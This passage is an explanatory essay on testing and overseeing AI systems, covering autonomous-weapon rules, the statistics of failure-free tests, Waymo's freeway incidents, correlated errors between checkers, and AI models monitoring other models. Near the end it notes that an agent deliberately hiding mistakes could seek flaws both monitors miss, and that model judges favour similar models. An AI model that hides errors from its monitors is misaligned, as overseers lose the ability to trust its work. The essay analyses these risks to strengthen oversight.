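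International rules are weaker. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that US and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft UN framework on autonomous weapons in September 2026. One would have required such weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and another would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Even with these safeguards, the framework would not have been legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that countries at further talks in November agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment.

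Michel's distinction suggests that "predictable" needed a definition anyway. No autonomous weapon could meet the requirement if commanders had to foresee its every action. But a treaty could reasonably require a weapon to perform in the field as it did in tests and to stay within a set area and time, and deleting the word removed that requirement too.

### What clean tests leave open

All these rules rely on testing, which raises the question of how many tests are enough. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

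(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system fails 0.1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. So a developer who sees 3,000 clean tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, but can't rule out that it is close to 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would lead to about 1,000 failures. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean tests a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*.

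| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

*Limits at 95% confidence.*

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. The table also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is optimistic. If the 3,000 tests are small variations on 30 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which can't rule out a failure rate of about 10%. The count also starts again when the developer updates the system, unless there is good reason to think the update didn't affect the behavior being tested.

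An explanation of the mechanism would help most here, because engineers who can show that a failure is impossible, or that it would need two separate parts to break at once, don't have to run three million tests to rule it out. They can rarely show this about today's language models, but they can sometimes show it about the software that restricts what a model can do.

### Waymo and the closed freeway

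Waymo's driverless taxis have a far longer record than most AI systems that act in the physical world. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company's analysis of those miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, which American insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

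Anyone deciding whether to take a ride can use these figures to predict the outcome, but they are averages. In the same study, which covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than human drivers', according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The Austin figure is less certain because Waymo has driven far fewer miles there than in Phoenix or San Francisco, but a passenger in Austin would still have been wrong to assume that the overall result applied there.

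Averages are even less informative about unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

Nobody could have predicted this from injury statistics. Suppose cars encounter such a closure once every million miles and always handle it badly. They would make about 270 mistakes in 270 million miles, but the injury rate would not change if nobody got hurt. According to Waymo, the November incident caused no collisions or injuries.

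The cars did something unexpected and the outcome was still safe, as the crash figures would suggest. But passengers aren't the only people who have to predict what the cars will do. A highway patrol officer who parks across a lane relies on drivers stopping behind the patrol car, and road crews assume that a closed road will stay empty. They need to know what a car will do in the next ten seconds, and Waymo's record over 270 million miles doesn't help them much with that.

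Several cars entered the closure, which also matters because cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. Many cars can therefore repeat one car's rare error wherever the situation arises. Human drivers misread signs too, but they differ in experience and attention, so one driver may misread a sign that the next reads correctly.

California responded by banning the cars from freeways. They continued to run on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. A regulator can impose such a ban without knowing why the software misread the closure, as long as it can tell freeways from city streets and enforce the ban.

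### Two checkers with different blind spots

People or systems that check the same work catch more flaws between them when they make different errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the flaws in some software. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the flaws, whereas if they miss the same flaws, 10% will still get through.

Error consistency, the κ of Geirhos and colleagues, covers the cases in between. If each checker misses a fraction *q* of the flaws, then

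share missed by both = *q*² + κ × *q*(1 − *q*).

If each checker misses 10% of the flaws (*q* = 10%), both miss 3.25% of them when κ is 0.25 and 5.5% when κ is 0.5. If the image-recognition κ scores described earlier applied to these checkers, two people (κ of 0.43) would both miss 4.9% of the flaws, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S (0.71) would both miss 7.4%, and a person and either network (0.07) would both miss 1.6%.

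When a system identifies a person at a distance by face or another physical trait, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps, but it probably removes fewer mistakes than it would if the two people's errors were independent, because faces that look alike to one person will often look alike to another.

Full independence is rare even between very different checkers, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and each checker misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 18%, so each checker misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are otherwise unrelated, both checkers will miss the same 1.64% of flaws, compared with 1% if they were fully independent.

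### AI systems that check AI systems

People can't read everything that AI agents produce, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. This works best if the models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) tested whether they do.

They measured similarity with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It resembles error consistency, but two models that give different wrong answers to a question count as disagreeing. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, not only the answers they pick. The score corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options and always put all their probability on one answer. By chance, both will be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they will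 agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 76%, the score is (0.76 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.31.

Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Networks' representations also converge, but this result concerns the answers themselves. If a company replaces both its agent and its checker with stronger models, each will make fewer errors, but the checker will be more likely to miss the errors the agent still makes.

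They also examined models as judges of other models' answers. One judge, Gemma 2 27B, graded 38 models on roughly 8,700 questions each. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A judge will have difficulty recognizing a mistake that it would have made itself.

In a third result, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more if the two models were less alike to begin with. The weaker model could then pass on knowledge that the stronger one lacked.

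These findings all concern models from 2024 or earlier answering questions with known answers. Current models may be more similar to one another, or less. They differ in some habits, such as how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models can differ greatly in how they follow a policy. Two models could therefore share most of their factual mistakes and still differ in whether they break rules. In that case, one would be more useful for monitoring the other's conduct than for checking its facts.

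A company can measure how often its two checkers miss the same flaws by planting 1,000 known flaws in otherwise good work and counting how many get past both. If each checker misses 100, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that number matters more than whether the checkers come from different developers. The test can mislead if the agent deliberately hides its mistakes, because the agent may look for flaws that both checkers would miss. Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment, such as running the code or refusing access to a file, are harder to get past by persuasion.

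### When unlike errors help and when they hurt

A person and an AI system that make different mistakes could work better together than two people. This is an argument for departing from biology, or at least against trying to make AI systems err as people do. If a system made exactly the same mistakes as its human checker, the checker could easily predict its behavior but would catch none of its errors.

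The benefit depends on whether the person checks the answers. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a careful reader misses one in ten of those errors. If the reader checks every answer, 1% of all answers remain wrong. If the reader accepts 80% of the answers without checking them, 8.2% remain wrong. Users often fail to notice errors in fluent text, so the higher figure may be closer to ordinary use.

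It also depends on how much the reviewer has time to check. Suppose two AI systems each make 100 errors in 10,000 documents. The first makes the kinds of errors people make, and 80 of them are in the 1,000 documents people find hardest. The reviewer knows to look there but catches only 60% of those 80, because the same things confuse her. The second system's errors are spread evenly across the documents. In the documents she checks, she catches 95% of these errors, because no person would make them, and 95% of the first system's other 20.

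| Documents the reviewer reads | Human-like errors left | Scattered errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| The 1,000 hardest | 52 | About 90 |
| All 10,000 | 33 | 5 |

*Hypothetical example.*

The system with unfamiliar errors is much safer than the predictable one if people review all of the output, but much less safe if they review only part of it. Partial review is probably more common, because companies adopt AI largely to save people's time. A second AI system could review everything, but this would help only if its errors differ enough from those of the system it checks.

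An error count also doesn't measure how much damage each error does. Organizations build their safeguards around the mistakes that people make. A hospital may double-check every dose for a child because staff are known to misplace decimal points. It probably has no check for a discharge letter that switches to another patient's history halfway through, because no doctor would make that mistake. An unfamiliar error like this can do more damage before anyone stops it, even if anyone who read the letter would notice it.

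A hospital that finds such an error can add a check for it, and the next one will do less harm. Aviation became safe this way, through investigations of accidents nobody had foreseen. This takes time and works only while the damage from each surprise is small enough to recover from. If a system could delete a database that has no backup or fire a weapon, a second checker has to review the action first, and the limits have to hold even if both the system and the checker are wrong.
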